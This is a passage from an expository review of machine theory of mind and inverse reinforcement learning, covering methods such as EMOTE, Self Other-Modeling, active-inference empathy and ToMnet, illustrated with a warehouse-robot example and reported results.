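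*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) builds a check of this kind into the inference. The robot learns what a person wants from demonstrations and from pushes on its arm. It estimates both the person's objective and how closely the person's actions follow each objective it can represent. If the actions fit every objective poorly, the robot treats its list of objectives as inadequate and learns less from the input.

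In the example, A could add the possibility that B's turns have nothing to do with either goal, so that north and east are equally likely. If A starts by giving that possibility a probability of one half, its probability rises to about 91% after the twenty crossings. The probability of goal 2 is then about 8%, instead of 94%.

The check can fail when a wrong goal explains the behaviour fairly well. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot may then mistake a missing objective for slight noise, especially if it can represent many objectives. A longer list of candidate goals is more likely to include the right one, but also more likely to include a wrong one that fits by accident.

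### The right list and the wrong habits

Even with a complete list, the 0.8 and 0.3 in the example come from A's policy, and B may drive differently. Elhadad and colleagues give the example of someone who always walks to the grocery shop through a park, although another route is just as short. An observer who knows this habit can rule out the shop as soon as the person sets off in another direction, which comparing route lengths alone wouldn't justify.

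They tested this in a gridworld with two goals, one north-east and one south-east. The simulated actor always took a shortest path, but went north first when heading for the northern goal and east first when heading for the southern one. A recogniser that had learned its own value function for each goal rated an eastward start as equally good for both. After seeing the first 20–40% of each path, it had an F1 score of about 0.3–0.5, which the researchers describe as effectively chance. F1 combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of true cases the recogniser finds, and its maximum is 1. Policies trained on the actor's own past trips scored 1.0 over the same range.

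The borrowed value functions did outperform policies copied directly from the actor's demonstrations when the actor had no such habits and the recogniser observed very little of its path. With two goals and a tenth of the path visible, the value functions scored 0.80 and the copied policies 0.73. The copied policies also needed examples of the actor pursuing every goal on the list, which A may not have for B.

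Training two robots in the same way could help here, because they may then share arbitrary habits as well as skills. But they may still break ties differently, and inference with SOM would then count B's habit as evidence about B's goal. Raileanu and colleagues assume that the other player is just like oneself, and leave departures from that assumption to future work.

### From a list of goals to adjustable weights

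A can't answer its question about battery drain by choosing from a list, as it could with destinations, because w can take any value. Lee and Kwon (2024), in *Episodic Future Thinking Mechanism for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead describe an agent's preferences by its *character*, a set of weights on the parts of the reward, such as speed and safety for a driver. Their agent receives a new random character in each training episode, so one network learns to act under many different preferences. The agent then watches another driver and adjusts the character input until its own policy makes the driver's actions as probable as possible.

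Robot A would need this to model a B with a different w. Suppose again that robots choose the ramp over the aisle with odds of e^(4−w) to 1, and that B takes the ramp on three trips out of ten. The best-fitting w makes those odds 3 to 7, so it is about 4.85. A would then predict that B will take the aisle on its next trip, while still using w = 2 for its own trips. If B had taken the aisle all ten times, a higher w would always fit better, so the estimate would be the highest value A's designers had allowed.

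In Lee and Kwon's driving simulations, agents that inferred characters accurately received more reward than existing multi-agent methods, whether the drivers' characters varied a little or a lot. The method still assumes that the designers have identified the right parts of the reward. If B avoids the ramp because its load is fragile, and A has no weight for fragility, A will attribute the detours to battery drain.

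Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) move further from SOM in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, objecting that many environments provide no list of goals. Their agent learns to predict the opponent's next action, what the opponent sees, the future state of the game, and the agent's own future reward. A further module learns how much weight to give each prediction in a given task. In tests that included poker and simulated football, the method matched or beat the best alternatives. But its internal summary of the opponent is tuned to help the agent earn reward, and does not give a readable estimate of what the opponent wants.

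Language models can also infer a partner's aims by imagining themselves in its place, and two recent experiments found different problems with this. *Mind or Message?* (2026) reports 160 negotiations between language-model agents whose true preferences the researchers knew. The researchers then froze the transcripts and changed one factor at a time. Changing an agent's own stake in the deal shifted its estimate of its partner's preferences, although nothing about the partner had changed. Rewriting the tone of the messages had far less effect. So an agent's own interests can bias an inference that is supposed to assume nothing about the partner's preferences.

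The other problem is that the two systems can be too similar. *Theory of Scene* (2026) tested pairs of agents that had to coordinate. When both ran on the same model, an agent that tried to predict its partner's action predicted its own intended action, which did not help the two settle who should do what. Two identical robots at the foot of the ramp have the same difficulty. If each predicts that the other will go up and gives way, both take the aisle. Prediction was more useful when the partner ran on a capable model from a different family, but it did not improve significantly when the partner ran on a weaker model from the same family. In both cases, prediction did worse than having the agents apply a common rule to the scene they shared.

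### Trusting the estimate only once it has evidence

A policy-based guess is least reliable in the first few moves, when A may already have to act on it. *Active inference*, a framework from neuroscience, is one way to handle this. An active-inference agent has a probabilistic model of its surroundings and chooses actions it expects to bring about preferred outcomes and reduce its uncertainty. Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, gave such agents separate representations of their own and others' beliefs and goals. Albarracin and colleagues build on that work in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, with an agent that models its partner by copying the structure of its own model.

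Their agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

The copy has the same possible outcomes and works in the same way as the original, but it leaves four numbers about the partner open: how inclined it is to cooperate, how strongly it responds to past moves, how consistently it acts on these tendencies, and how much it cares about the other player's payoff. The agent keeps many guesses, called *particles*, each with its own set of four numbers. After each round it multiplies every particle's weight by the probability that the particle had given to the partner's actual move. The weighted average of the particles is the learned prediction, which the agent mixes with a default:

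prediction = r × learned prediction + (1 − r) × default prediction

The reliability *r* is low when the weight is spread evenly over the particles, and it rises as the weight concentrates on a few. In an invented example, the particles give cooperation a probability of 0.9 and the default gives it 0.3. The agent then predicts cooperation with probability 0.42 when *r* is 0.2 and 0.78 when *r* is 0.8. The default leans towards defection because it treats the partner as caring only about its own payoff.

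This protects the agent from acting on a handful of observations, but r measures how much the particles agree, not whether they are right. In the repair bench example, A's 94% confidence in goal 2 would also have counted as fairly reliable.

### Unequal concern and exploitation

Apart from a term that rewards gaining information, the agent scores each action as (1 − λ) times its own expected payoff plus λ times its partner's, where λ is its concern for the partner. Without random noise in its choices, the payoffs give the following thresholds:

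| Expected move of the partner | Score for cooperating | Score for defecting | Agent cooperates if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 5λ | 1 | λ > 0.2 |
| Cooperate | 3 | 5 − 5λ | λ > 0.4 |

When both players had the same λ and looked only one round ahead, they cooperated with each other in 1.4% of rounds at λ = 0.1, 78.2% at 0.3 and 99.7% at 0.5. Planning three rounds ahead reduced cooperation at λ = 0.3 to 59.7%, because the agents gave more weight to the gains from defecting.

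The table also shows why a more accurate prediction can make an agent less cooperative. If λ is between 0.2 and 0.4, the agent cooperates with a partner it expects to defect but defects against one it expects to cooperate. The effect was small in the simulations. When Albarracin and colleagues let agents learn about their partners, mutual cooperation fell from 45.0% to 43.2% at λ = 0.2 and from 87.0% to 85.6% at λ = 0.3.

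Cooperation broke down when only one player cared about the other. With one player's λ fixed at 0.5, lowering the other's from 0.5 to 0.2 cut mutual cooperation from 99.5% to 44.3%. The less concerned player earned more on average, and its advantage generally grew with the difference in λ. In the extreme case, a player with λ = 0 defects and collects 5 points while a player with λ = 1 cooperates and gets nothing.

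This exploitation comes from unequal concern and can happen even when neither player misjudges what the other wants. Both players have the same payoffs, and the researchers ran this test with λ fixed and the learning of partner parameters switched off. A player with λ = 1 cooperates even when it is certain its partner will defect, because cooperating gives the partner 5 points instead of 1. A lower λ would protect this player, but a better model of its partner would not. By contrast, A gave up the ramp to a B that preferred the aisle because A had estimated w wrongly, and a better model of B would have prevented that loss.

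## Translating the other's situation into one's own terms

Lee and Kwon's agent can try out different values of w because its designers trained it on many of them. Robot A learned only with w = 2, so its network has no input for w, but A can still change the situation it evaluates. If B loses 5 points per unit of battery drain and avoids the ramp, A can work out what kind of warehouse would make it avoid the ramp too. It would do so, for example, if every route drained two and a half times as much battery. A's own value function would then score the ramp at 10 − 5 − 10 = −5 and the aisle at 10 − 9 − 5 = −4, which are exactly B's scores in the real building.

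In 2024, Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues presented *EMOTE* ("Explainable architecture for Modelling the Other through Empathy"), a method that trains a neural network to find translations of this kind.

### Chocolate, liquorice and the wrapper

Suppose I love chocolate and dislike liquorice, and I see someone happily eating liquorice. I can understand their enjoyment and estimate how strong it is by imagining that they are eating chocolate. If I projected my own taste for liquorice onto them instead, I would conclude that they are having a bad time. In this example from Senadeera and colleagues, my chocolate and the other person's liquorice are *analogous features*. Two agents are analogous if every feature that one values has a counterpart that the other values to a similar degree. A feature can be its own counterpart, like the wrapper, which both people treat the same way.

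This assumes less than direct projection, because the two agents can have different or even opposite tastes. It still assumes that their tastes are about equally strong. If someone only mildly prefers liquorice to an empty plate, I would wrongly infer that they like it as much as I love chocolate.

*EMOTE*, an earlier version of the work (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2023), defines analogous features by behaviour instead. A set of features is analogous if replacing it with another set produces a situation in which the source system would act as the target did. The *degree of analogy* between two agents is the fraction of features for which such a replacement is possible. In the paper's example, Agent 1 wants green pellets and Agent 2 wants red ones. Agent 2 moves left towards a red pellet, while Agent 1, in the same position, would move down towards a green one. If the two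 pellets swap places, Agent 1 would move left too.

The two definitions are not equivalent. The first is about how much each agent values a feature, and the second is only about what each agent does, which is all an observer can see.

### From an observed move to a reward

In EMOTE, the source system is a learner that is still in training, and the target follows a fixed policy. The method has five steps:

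1. The learner trains its value function Q on its own rewards, as an ordinary DQN would.
2. It takes a state as the target saw it, together with the action the target chose there. A second network, the *Imagination Network*, rewrites that state as an *empathetic state*.
3. A copy of the learner's Q scores every action in the empathetic state. Training adjusts the Imagination Network until the copy gives its highest score to the action the target chose. This training leaves the copy alone, although the learner replaces it with its current Q every few episodes.
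4. The learner takes the copy's scores in the empathetic state as the target's scores in the original state.
5. It calculates the target's reward from those scores.

The last step inverts the Bellman equation, the rule behind the usual DQN estimate. Subtracting the discounted value of the best next action leaves the reward:

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ × max Q(s′,a′)

In an invented example, γ is 0.9 and the target steps onto one of its pellets. After translation, the copy scores that step at 19 and the best action in the next state at 10, so the inferred reward is 19 − 0.9 × 10 = 10. If the copy had scored the step at 8, with the same next state, the inferred reward would be 8 − 9 = −1, which looks like the penalty for an ordinary step.

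The learner can use the target's moves one at a time as they come in, so it does not need complete recordings of the target's trips. It also does not need a list of possible goals or a separate value function for the target.

### Keeping the translation close to the original

The Imagination Network could satisfy the third step with almost any picture that makes the learner go left. To prevent this, Senadeera and colleagues train it on a loss with two parts:

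loss = (1 − δ) × action error + δ × change to the state

To calculate the action error, the method turns the copy's scores into probabilities with a softmax, which gives higher-scoring actions higher probabilities. It then takes the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the target's actual move. A probability of 0.9 gives an error of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives an error of about 2.3. The second part adds up the absolute differences between the original and rewritten states, so that walls and floors stay as they are unless changing them helps explain the move.

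The weight δ ranges from 0 to 1. At δ = 1, the network learns only to reproduce the original state, and the method becomes direct projection, as in Empathic DQN. At δ = 0, the network can rewrite the state in any way that reproduces the target's actions. High values worked better, partly because they kept common features such as walls recognisable to the copy of Q. In one game, the researchers began with δ = 1 and lowered it only after the network could reproduce states almost exactly.

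EMOTE starts from projection and departs from it where the target's behaviour requires. The two parts of the loss generally conflict, because reducing the action error often requires changing the state. Senadeera and colleagues note in the 2023 version that this can make training unstable.

### The Sympathy method and its scaling problem

EMOTE grew out of a method that Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022) describe in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In that method, the learner tries to infer the target's rewards without using its own value function, then trains on a mixture of both agents' rewards.

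For the inference, they used a technique from *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning* (Klein, Piot and colleagues, 2013). A classifier learns to predict the target's action, and its score for each action stands in for Q. A regression then turns those scores into rewards. Klein and colleagues prove that the observed policy is nearly optimal for the reward their method computes, but a reward function can meet that guarantee without being the one the target was trained on.

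The Sympathy method then calculates how much weight the learner should give its own reward by comparing the best value each agent could expect after the learner's action. The learner gives more weight to its own reward if the target would end up much better off than the learner, and more to the target's reward if the target would end up much worse off. Senadeera and colleagues tried this in a version of Pacman where Pacman was the learner and a ghost was the target. In the smallest maze, the learner's weight on its own reward settled at 0.27 for moves that harmed the ghost and 0.86 for moves that got Pacman killed. Pacman won often and harmed the ghost less than a selfish Pacman did.

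A mixture like this makes sense only if both rewards are on the same scale, and behaviour does not reveal the scale. If a target always takes its best route, doubling all its rewards does not change its behaviour but does double its influence on the mixture. The researchers therefore multiplied all the inferred rewards by one number, chosen so that their absolute values added up to the same total as those of the learner's rewards.

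This fixes the total but not how it is divided among events. Pacman lost 1 point per step. In the smallest maze, the scaled estimates had the ghost losing 257 points per step, nearly as much as the 290 it lost when Pacman harmed it. In the next maze, the estimates were 224 for a step and 150 for being harmed, so an ordinary step looked worse for the ghost than being harmed. One possible cause is that a classifier learns only how actions compare within a state, which doesn't determine the overall level of the scores. With γ = 0.9, raising or lowering every score by 100 changes the reward for every move by 10, and the regression can assign that change to the feature "took a step".

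The inferred rewards also varied with the layout. In two gridworlds where only the learner could open a door for the target, the inferred reward for the door was 10.8 in the first and −2.3 in the second. Senadeera and colleagues explain that opening the door helped the target at once in the first gridworld and only later, if at all, in the second. The first gridworld also recorded only the moment of opening, while the second recorded every moment the door was open.

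In *Empathetic Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a short outline of her doctoral work, Senadeera (2022) instead proposed mapping rewards between the two agents. She suggested separating the rewards that both agents share, such as the penalty for being harmed, from those specific to each agent's task. EMOTE does not make that division in advance, and its Imagination Network learns which features need a counterpart.

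### Four games of help and harm

Senadeera and colleagues tested EMOTE in gridworlds where each agent saw a 5-by-5 patch around itself. In the two assistive games, each agent collects pellets of its own colour, and only the learner can open a door, by stepping on a button. The door traps the target in Assistive 1 and closes off one of the target's pellets in Assistive 2.

In the adversarial games, the target can harm the learner, which ends the game. If the learner steps on a button, it can harm the target for a limited time instead, and it earns points for doing so. Both agents collect pellets in Adversarial 1, while the target in Adversarial 2 only tries to harm the learner.

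The researchers built two versions of the Imagination Network, one that rewrites the state square by square and one that rewrites the whole image at once. They also wrote a translation by hand, which swapped the colours of the two agents' pellets and made the button invisible, because the target cannot press it. They compared all three with a selfish learner and the Sympathy method.

| Game | Measure | Selfish | Sympathy | EMOTE, by square | EMOTE, whole image | Translation by hand |
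|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive 1 | Door opened | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| | Learner won | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Assistive 2 | Door opened | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| | Learner won | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Adversarial 1 | Target harmed | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| | Learner won | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Adversarial 2 | Target harmed | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
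| | Learner won | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

The clearest gain is in Adversarial 1. The selfish learner harmed the target at a rate of 0.50 and the Sympathy method at 0.45 ± 0.15, compared with 0.24 ± 0.12 for the square-by-square version of EMOTE and 0.17 ± 0.10 for the whole-image version. The paper gives a range for each figure but doesn't define the ranges. The whole-image version's range lies entirely below the Sympathy method's, while the square-by-square version's slightly overlaps it.

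In Adversarial 2, EMOTE caused about as much harm as the Sympathy method but won more often, though still far less often than the selfish learner. In Assistive 1, the Sympathy method already performed as well as possible, and the whole-image version of EMOTE opened the door less often.

In Assistive 2, both versions of EMOTE opened the door about twice as often as a learner with the handwritten translation, although the researchers had designed that translation to express the correct analogy. In the 2023 version of their paper, Senadeera and colleagues suggest that this happened because EMOTE usually turned the learner's pellets into floor. The learner had far more experience of floor than of the target's pellets, so its Q was more accurate there. Whatever the reason, a learner can open the door more often without modelling the target more faithfully, so these rates are indirect evidence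 about the inference.

### Three agents and four ways to infer a reward

The researchers compared EMOTE with three established IRL methods in another game. The learner shared a grid with two targets, and each of the three agents had pellets of its own colour. The learner earned nothing for taking another agent's pellets but could step on them as a shortcut. To discourage this, the researchers trained it on a weighted mixture of its own reward and the sum of the two targets' inferred rewards.

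The comparison included CSI, the technique from Klein and colleagues that the Sympathy method used. SCIRL also uses classification but assumes that the scores are a weighted sum of features. Relative Entropy compares the target's behaviour with that of a random policy.

| Method | Learner won | Pellets taken from target 1 | Pellets taken from target 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.95 | 2.38 | 1.66 |
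| EMOTE, by square | 0.93 | 1.88 | 1.25 |
| EMOTE, whole image | 0.93 | 1.75 | 1.08 |
| CSI | 0.87 | 1.87 | 1.33 |
| SCIRL | 0.96 | 2.29 | 1.72 |
| Relative Entropy | 0.94 | 1.90 | 1.26 |
| Translation by hand | 0.91 | 1.75 | 1.08 |

The whole-image version of EMOTE took the fewest pellets of any inference method and matched the handwritten translation. But the differences are small. The pellet counts have ranges of about ± 0.3 to 0.4, so this version's range overlaps with those of all three IRL methods and even the selfish learner. The square-by-square version did almost exactly as well as Relative Entropy.

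The inferred rewards differed more than the behaviour did. Both versions of EMOTE found a clearly positive reward for each target's own pellets, which SCIRL and Relative Entropy did not do consistently. CSI attached a large penalty to every step, as it had in the Pacman mazes. In the assistive games, EMOTE's estimates stayed similar when the layout changed, while the Sympathy method's estimate for the button changed sign.

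These results show that EMOTE is more consistent. It is harder to tell whether it is more accurate, because Senadeera and colleagues judged the inferred rewards by how closely they resembled the learner's own. EMOTE has an advantage on that measure because it passes every state through the learner's Q, so its numbers tend to be on the learner's scale whatever the target's scale is. A stricter test would be to train targets on known rewards of different sizes, such as 10 points per pellet for one and 3 for another, and check whether the rewards EMOTE infers reflect the difference.

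### Does the method find a unique reward?

Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. If an agent moves from one point to another, the second point may attract it or the first may repel it. Senadeera and colleagues give this example and claim that EMOTE solves the problem by referring to the learner's own values. They reason that as the learner's Q converges during training, the scores EMOTE gives the target converge too, and the inverted Bellman equation then yields one reward function.

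The equation gives a single reward for a given Q, since it is only a subtraction. In *IQ-Learn*, Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues prove a related result for *soft* Q-functions, which suit agents that choose better actions more often but with some randomness. For any fixed policy, each reward function corresponds to exactly one soft Q-function, and vice versa.

But EMOTE has to derive the target's Q from the learner's Q and a translation, and several translations can explain the same moves. In the example of the agent that moves from one point to another, a learner from the adversarial games would make the same move if there were a pellet at the end or an enemy at the start, because it has experience of both. The learner's Q can score both situations, so it doesn't show whether the target was attracted or repelled.

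The same thing happens at the warehouse junction. Suppose A's state lists the length and battery drain of each route, and that B, with w = 5, prefers the aisle by 1 point. A can reproduce that preference in at least three ways:

| What A imagines | A's score for the ramp | A's score for the aisle | Change to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes drain 2.5 times as much | −5 | −4 | 4.5 |
| Only the ramp drains more, 3.5 units instead of 2 | −2 | −1 | 1.5 |
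| The aisle has 6 steps instead of 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The last column adds up the changes in steps and battery units. Under all three translations, A prefers the aisle by 1 point, so the softmax gives the same probabilities and the action error is identical. The other part of the loss is lowest for the second translation, which changes the least, but B's actual scores are those of the first. If the trip is a single action and nothing follows it, these scores are also the inferred rewards, so the reward for taking the aisle could be −4, −1 or 2, depending on the translation.

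Observing B further would rule out some translations. If B chooses a 7-step aisle over a 9-step one with the same battery drain, the third translation fails, because it would turn 9 steps into 6 and predict the opposite choice. But A could also use the first translation and add 3 steps to every route. The scores would then be −8 and −7, and because every route's score drops by the same amount, no choice between routes could reveal the mistake.

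*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that when agents choose by softmax, adding the same amount to the scores of all actions in a state leaves the policy unchanged, so behaviour alone identifies only a class of reward functions. To select one member of the class, an analyst has to add a *normalisation*, such as a known reward for doing nothing. EMOTE uses the analogy with the learner for this purpose. An analyst may have independent evidence for the reward of doing nothing, but EMOTE has only the target's moves, which fit a wrong analogy as well as the right one if both predict the same choices.

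In EMOTE's assistive games, both versions of the Imagination Network and the handwritten translation gave the target a positive reward for its pellets, but the size of the reward differed. They used the same equation with different translations. EMOTE therefore gives one reward function for each translation, which narrows the choice but doesn't show that the reward function is right.

For some purposes this doesn't matter. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that all the reward functions in the class agree on how much better one policy is than another, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. All three translations at the junction imply that B would lose 1 point by having to take the ramp. But they differ on whether B would benefit if A carried its parcel. B would save 4 points, but the third translation implies that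 it would lose 2. B's choice of route doesn't show which translation is right, because B could not decline the delivery.

### Inspecting the imagined states

Senadeera and colleagues have a partial answer to this objection. Their translations are pictures, so a person can compare the original state with the rewritten one and see which analogy the network has found. An ordinary IRL method produces a list of numbers with no such explanation.

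The pictures were often sensible. The network usually repainted the target's pellets in the learner's colour and turned the learner's pellets into floor, which fits a target that wants only its own pellets. In the adversarial games, it also learned an analogy that didn't involve colour. The state included a number for the button, which was 1 when the learner could harm the target and 0 when the target could harm the learner. In Adversarial 1, the square-by-square version turned 0 into 0.76 on average and 1 into 0.24. Moving each value toward its opposite is correct because a target in danger behaves like a learner in danger, and each is in danger when the other can harm it. In Adversarial 2, the averages were 0.85 and 0.15, with a range of ± 0.32.

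Inspection can also expose a doubtful analogy. In Assistive 2, the network sometimes turned the button into one of the learner's pellets. Senadeera and colleagues had expected this, because the button lies in front of the door and the target heads for the door much as the learner heads for a pellet. But the target can't press the button and gets nothing from standing on it, so the network has represented a place on the way to the goal as the goal itself. A person would need to know the rules to see this, because the target's movements alone give no reason to object to the picture.

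It is harder to see how strongly the target values something. If A imagines a steeper ramp, an engineer may find that a reasonable explanation of why B takes the aisle. But the picture would look much the same whether the ramp was worth −2 or −5 to A, so the engineer couldn't use it to tell which number is right for B. Inspection checks whether an analogy makes sense to someone who already knows something about the target. To learn the size of the reward, A's owner would have to ask B's owner or find a situation in which B's choice depends on it.

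### Targets that do not fit

Senadeera and colleagues suggest using EMOTE for football players on opposing sides, since scoring means the same to both, or for two cleaning robots, one that vacuums and one that mops. They name two kinds of target for which it would work poorly.

Translation can be difficult when the target has richer goals than the learner. A learner that has only ever sought one kind of pellet has little that corresponds to three things the target values to different degrees. The Imagination Network may turn all three into the same pellet, which would give the learner a crude model of the target.

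The other case is a target whose goals have no counterpart among the learner's own. The researchers give the example of a learner that collects items and a target that explores. In the warehouse, B might earn points for mapping corners it has not visited. A could represent this as a parcel in each corner, but a corner earns B nothing after the first visit. Unless the state records where B has been, the network would receive the same input for a corner before and after the visit, so it could not determine when to remove the parcel.

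EMOTE also needs access to the state as the target saw it, the action the target took and the state that followed. Senadeera and colleagues assume that this information is available, as it would be among robots that share their sensor data. Competing courier firms may be as unwilling to share a camera feed as a value function. A could try to reconstruct B's view from its own camera, but it would then have the same difficulty with swapping places as Empathic DQN, and it could mistake any error in the reconstruction for a difference in preferences.

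The two systems must also share a state space and an action space. A's Q has to accept the rewritten state as input, and "turn left" has to mean the same thing for both. Robots of the same make often meet this condition. A wheeled robot and a legged one would also need their actions translated before EMOTE could compare what they do.

Finally, the target's policy must stay fixed. If B's owner keeps training B, the Imagination Network will learn from a mixture of old and new behaviour. Senadeera and colleagues also point out in the 2023 version that each target needs its own Imagination Network, so a learner working among fifty robots would have to train fifty networks. They suggest that one network might learn several translations at once, which would be easiest if the targets differed from the learner in similar ways.

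## Using trained models as a starting estimate and correcting it

EMOTE keeps A's value function fixed and rewrites the situation that A feeds into it. A could instead copy its value function, treat the copy as a first guess about B's, and adjust it to fit what B does, without rewriting the situation. A's projection of its own preferences onto B then becomes a prior that evidence can correct, but A has to decide how much a few observations should change it.

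### Starting from one trained agent

*Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) describes a system that makes such corrections using only a series of pictures of a grid. The pictures don't label the actions or mark which moving object is an agent, whereas IRL usually works from recordings that pair each situation with the action the agent took in it.

The source system has learned one game and the target another, but they have the same design. An encoder turns a picture of the grid into a compact description of the state of the world. A world model predicts which state will follow each action. A Q-network scores states, so the agent can score an action by scoring the state it expects to reach. The observing system starts with a copy of the source's three networks, and for each pair of successive pictures it does the following:

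1. It encodes the first picture, as a guess at how the target perceives the situation.
2. It predicts the state that would follow each possible action.
3. It scores those states and turns the scores into action probabilities with a softmax.
4. It combines the predicted states, weighted by these probabilities, into one prediction of what happens next.
5. It compares this prediction with its encoding of the second picture, and adjusts the networks to reduce the difference.

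The system isn't given the target's action, so it considers every possible action and favours values that make the observed outcome likely. It could partly avoid the problem by giving every action a similar probability and relying on the world model to explain the outcome. To prevent this, Kuhn and colleagues penalise evenly spread probabilities.

Three more penalties keep the copy close to the original. Each is the average squared difference between the parameters of one copied network and those of its original. The researchers multiply the penalty by 100 for the encoder and by 1,000 for the world model and the Q-network. Different multipliers would make more sense for A and B. The robots have the same motors, so A should keep the world model close to its own, but B's owner chooses w, so A should let the Q-network change more freely.

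In the test, the source had learned a food game on a 15-by-15 grid, earning 1 point for each of three food items. The target had learned an edge game, earning 1 point for reaching the lower-left edge. Both games deducted 0.01 points per step. The researchers added a decoy that moved at random. After watching the target, the system had to play the edge game itself, using the values it had inferred. Over five runs, its score after 35 episodes was far above a random walk's and was approaching the trained agent's.

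So a system that began with the values of a food collector learned to act like an agent that wanted something else. It is unclear how much this prior helped, because Kuhn and colleagues report no run without it. A system that started from random parameters might also have learned the edge game, since the game's goal is always in the same part of the grid.

The decoy raises a similar doubt. The researchers argue that the system must have distinguished the agent from the decoy because its prior about agents fit the decoy's random movement poorly. But no model can predict a random walk, so a system without that prior might also have learned to rely on the one object it could predict. A box on a conveyor belt would be a harder decoy, because it moves predictably without pursuing anything.

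Kuhn and colleagues chose a source with the same structure as the target and did not test how performance falls as the two become less alike. They also have not systematically examined how much the results depend on the penalty multipliers, which set how much weight the system gives its starting point.

### How far the estimate should move

A squared penalty is mathematically equivalent to assuming that the target's parameters follow a bell curve centred on the source's. A stronger penalty corresponds to a narrower curve.

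Suppose the mean battery weight in the fleet is 2. A watches B, and each observation suggests that B's w is 6, with an error whose standard deviation is 1. An observation here has to cover several trips, because a single trip shows only which route B preferred. If *s* is the standard deviation of w across the fleet and *n* is the number of observations, Bayes' rule gives:

estimate of w = (2/s² + 6n) / (1/s² + n)

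The fleet's mean therefore counts for as much as 1/s² observations of B, where s is the standard deviation across robots in the fleet. That is one observation if s is 1, and 25 if s is 0.2.

| Observations of B | Estimate if s = 1 | Estimate if s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 2.55 |
| 25 | 5.85 | 4 |

B takes the aisle if its w is above 4. With s = 1, A's estimate of w reaches 4 after one observation and exceeds it after two. With s = 0.2, A keeps predicting that B will take the ramp until the 26th observation, even though every observation suggests that w is 6.

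After four observations with s = 0.2, A would also be confident in its wrong estimate of 2.55, with a standard deviation of only 0.19. With s = 1, the standard deviation is 0.45, so the estimate is less precise, but it is much closer to the truth. A narrow prior is still better if the robots really are that similar, because it keeps a few odd trips from changing A's estimate much, but this calculation doesn't determine which spread is right.

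The shape of the curve matters too. Even with s = 1, a robot with w = 6 is four standard deviations from the mean, and under a bell curve only about one robot in 30,000 would be that far above it. The real fleet may be different. Suppose nine robots in ten belong to firms with plenty of chargers and have w = 2, while the tenth belongs to a firm with few chargers and has w = 6. If A assumed a bell curve with the same mean and spread as this fleet, it would estimate B's w at about 4.5 after one observation of 6. If A knew about the two groups, the same observation would make it more than 99% sure that B belonged to the second, and it would use 6.

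Kuhn and colleagues' penalties work on thousands of parameters at once. A small change in a network's parameters can alter its preferences a lot, while a large change may not alter them at all, so a narrow curve around A's parameters is not the same as a belief that B's preferences are close to A's. One trained model gives A a centre for the curve, but A needs data on more robots to estimate its width and shape.

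### Learning the prior from a population

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a neural network called ToMnet to learn such a prior from the behavior of many agents. For each agent, ToMnet receives some past episodes, sometimes none, and predicts what the agent will do in a new grid. Its input includes the whole grid and the agent's moves, but not the agent's rewards or parameters. Unlike Self Other-Modeling, ToMnet has no policy of its own to use as a model of the other agent, and it does not rely on the two being similar.

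During training, the network's parameters come to represent what the agents in the population have in common, which is the prior. These parameters stay fixed when the network is applied to a new agent. One module condenses each of the agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers and adds the lists together to summarize how this agent differs from others. A second module summarizes the current episode, and a third uses both summaries to predict the agent's next action, the object it will take and the places it will visit.

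In the simplest experiment the exact answer is available for comparison. The agents ignored their surroundings and chose among five actions with fixed probabilities. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α sets how evenly agents spread their choices. At α = 0.01, almost every agent had one strong favourite, which differed from agent to agent. At α = 3, most agents mixed their actions. Under the standard form of the distribution, an observer that has seen an agent move left *n* times out of *n* should expect it to move left again with this probability:

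P(left) = (α + n) / (5α + n)

After a single move left, the probability that the agent moves left again is 0.96 in the first population and 0.25 in the second. It is higher in the first because agents there differ so sharply from one another that one move nearly identifies an agent's favourite. After training on 1,000 agents from a population, ToMnet came close to the exact probabilities without being given the formula or α.

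When ToMnet was trained on a mixture of the two kinds of agent, it also learned to expect both kinds and adjusted its predictions to the agent it was watching. A would need the same ability in a fleet with two kinds of owner. The prior was less useful outside the population it came from, so an observer trained on one kind of agent made worse predictions about another.

Next, the researchers used agents that each had fixed preferences among four objects and planned a path to one of them. Before seeing a particular agent move, ToMnet predicted behavior common to all the agents, such as leaving a corner or taking the only object within reach. As it saw more of an agent's past moves, its predictions became about as good as those of Bayesian IRL, according to the conference version of the paper. Rabinowitz and colleagues expect ToMnet to need more data than Bayesian IRL when agents really are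 slightly noisy planners, but to work better when they are not.

In one version, a fifth of the agents lost 0.5 points per move instead of 0.01, so they usually went for the nearest object. ToMnet could often tell the two groups apart from one path. If an agent had made a long trip to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek orange objects again from anywhere. If it had taken a nearby green object, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would take whatever was closest next time. A needs to make this kind of inference when B takes a short route, since B may have chosen it because of where it leads or because B dislikes long trips.

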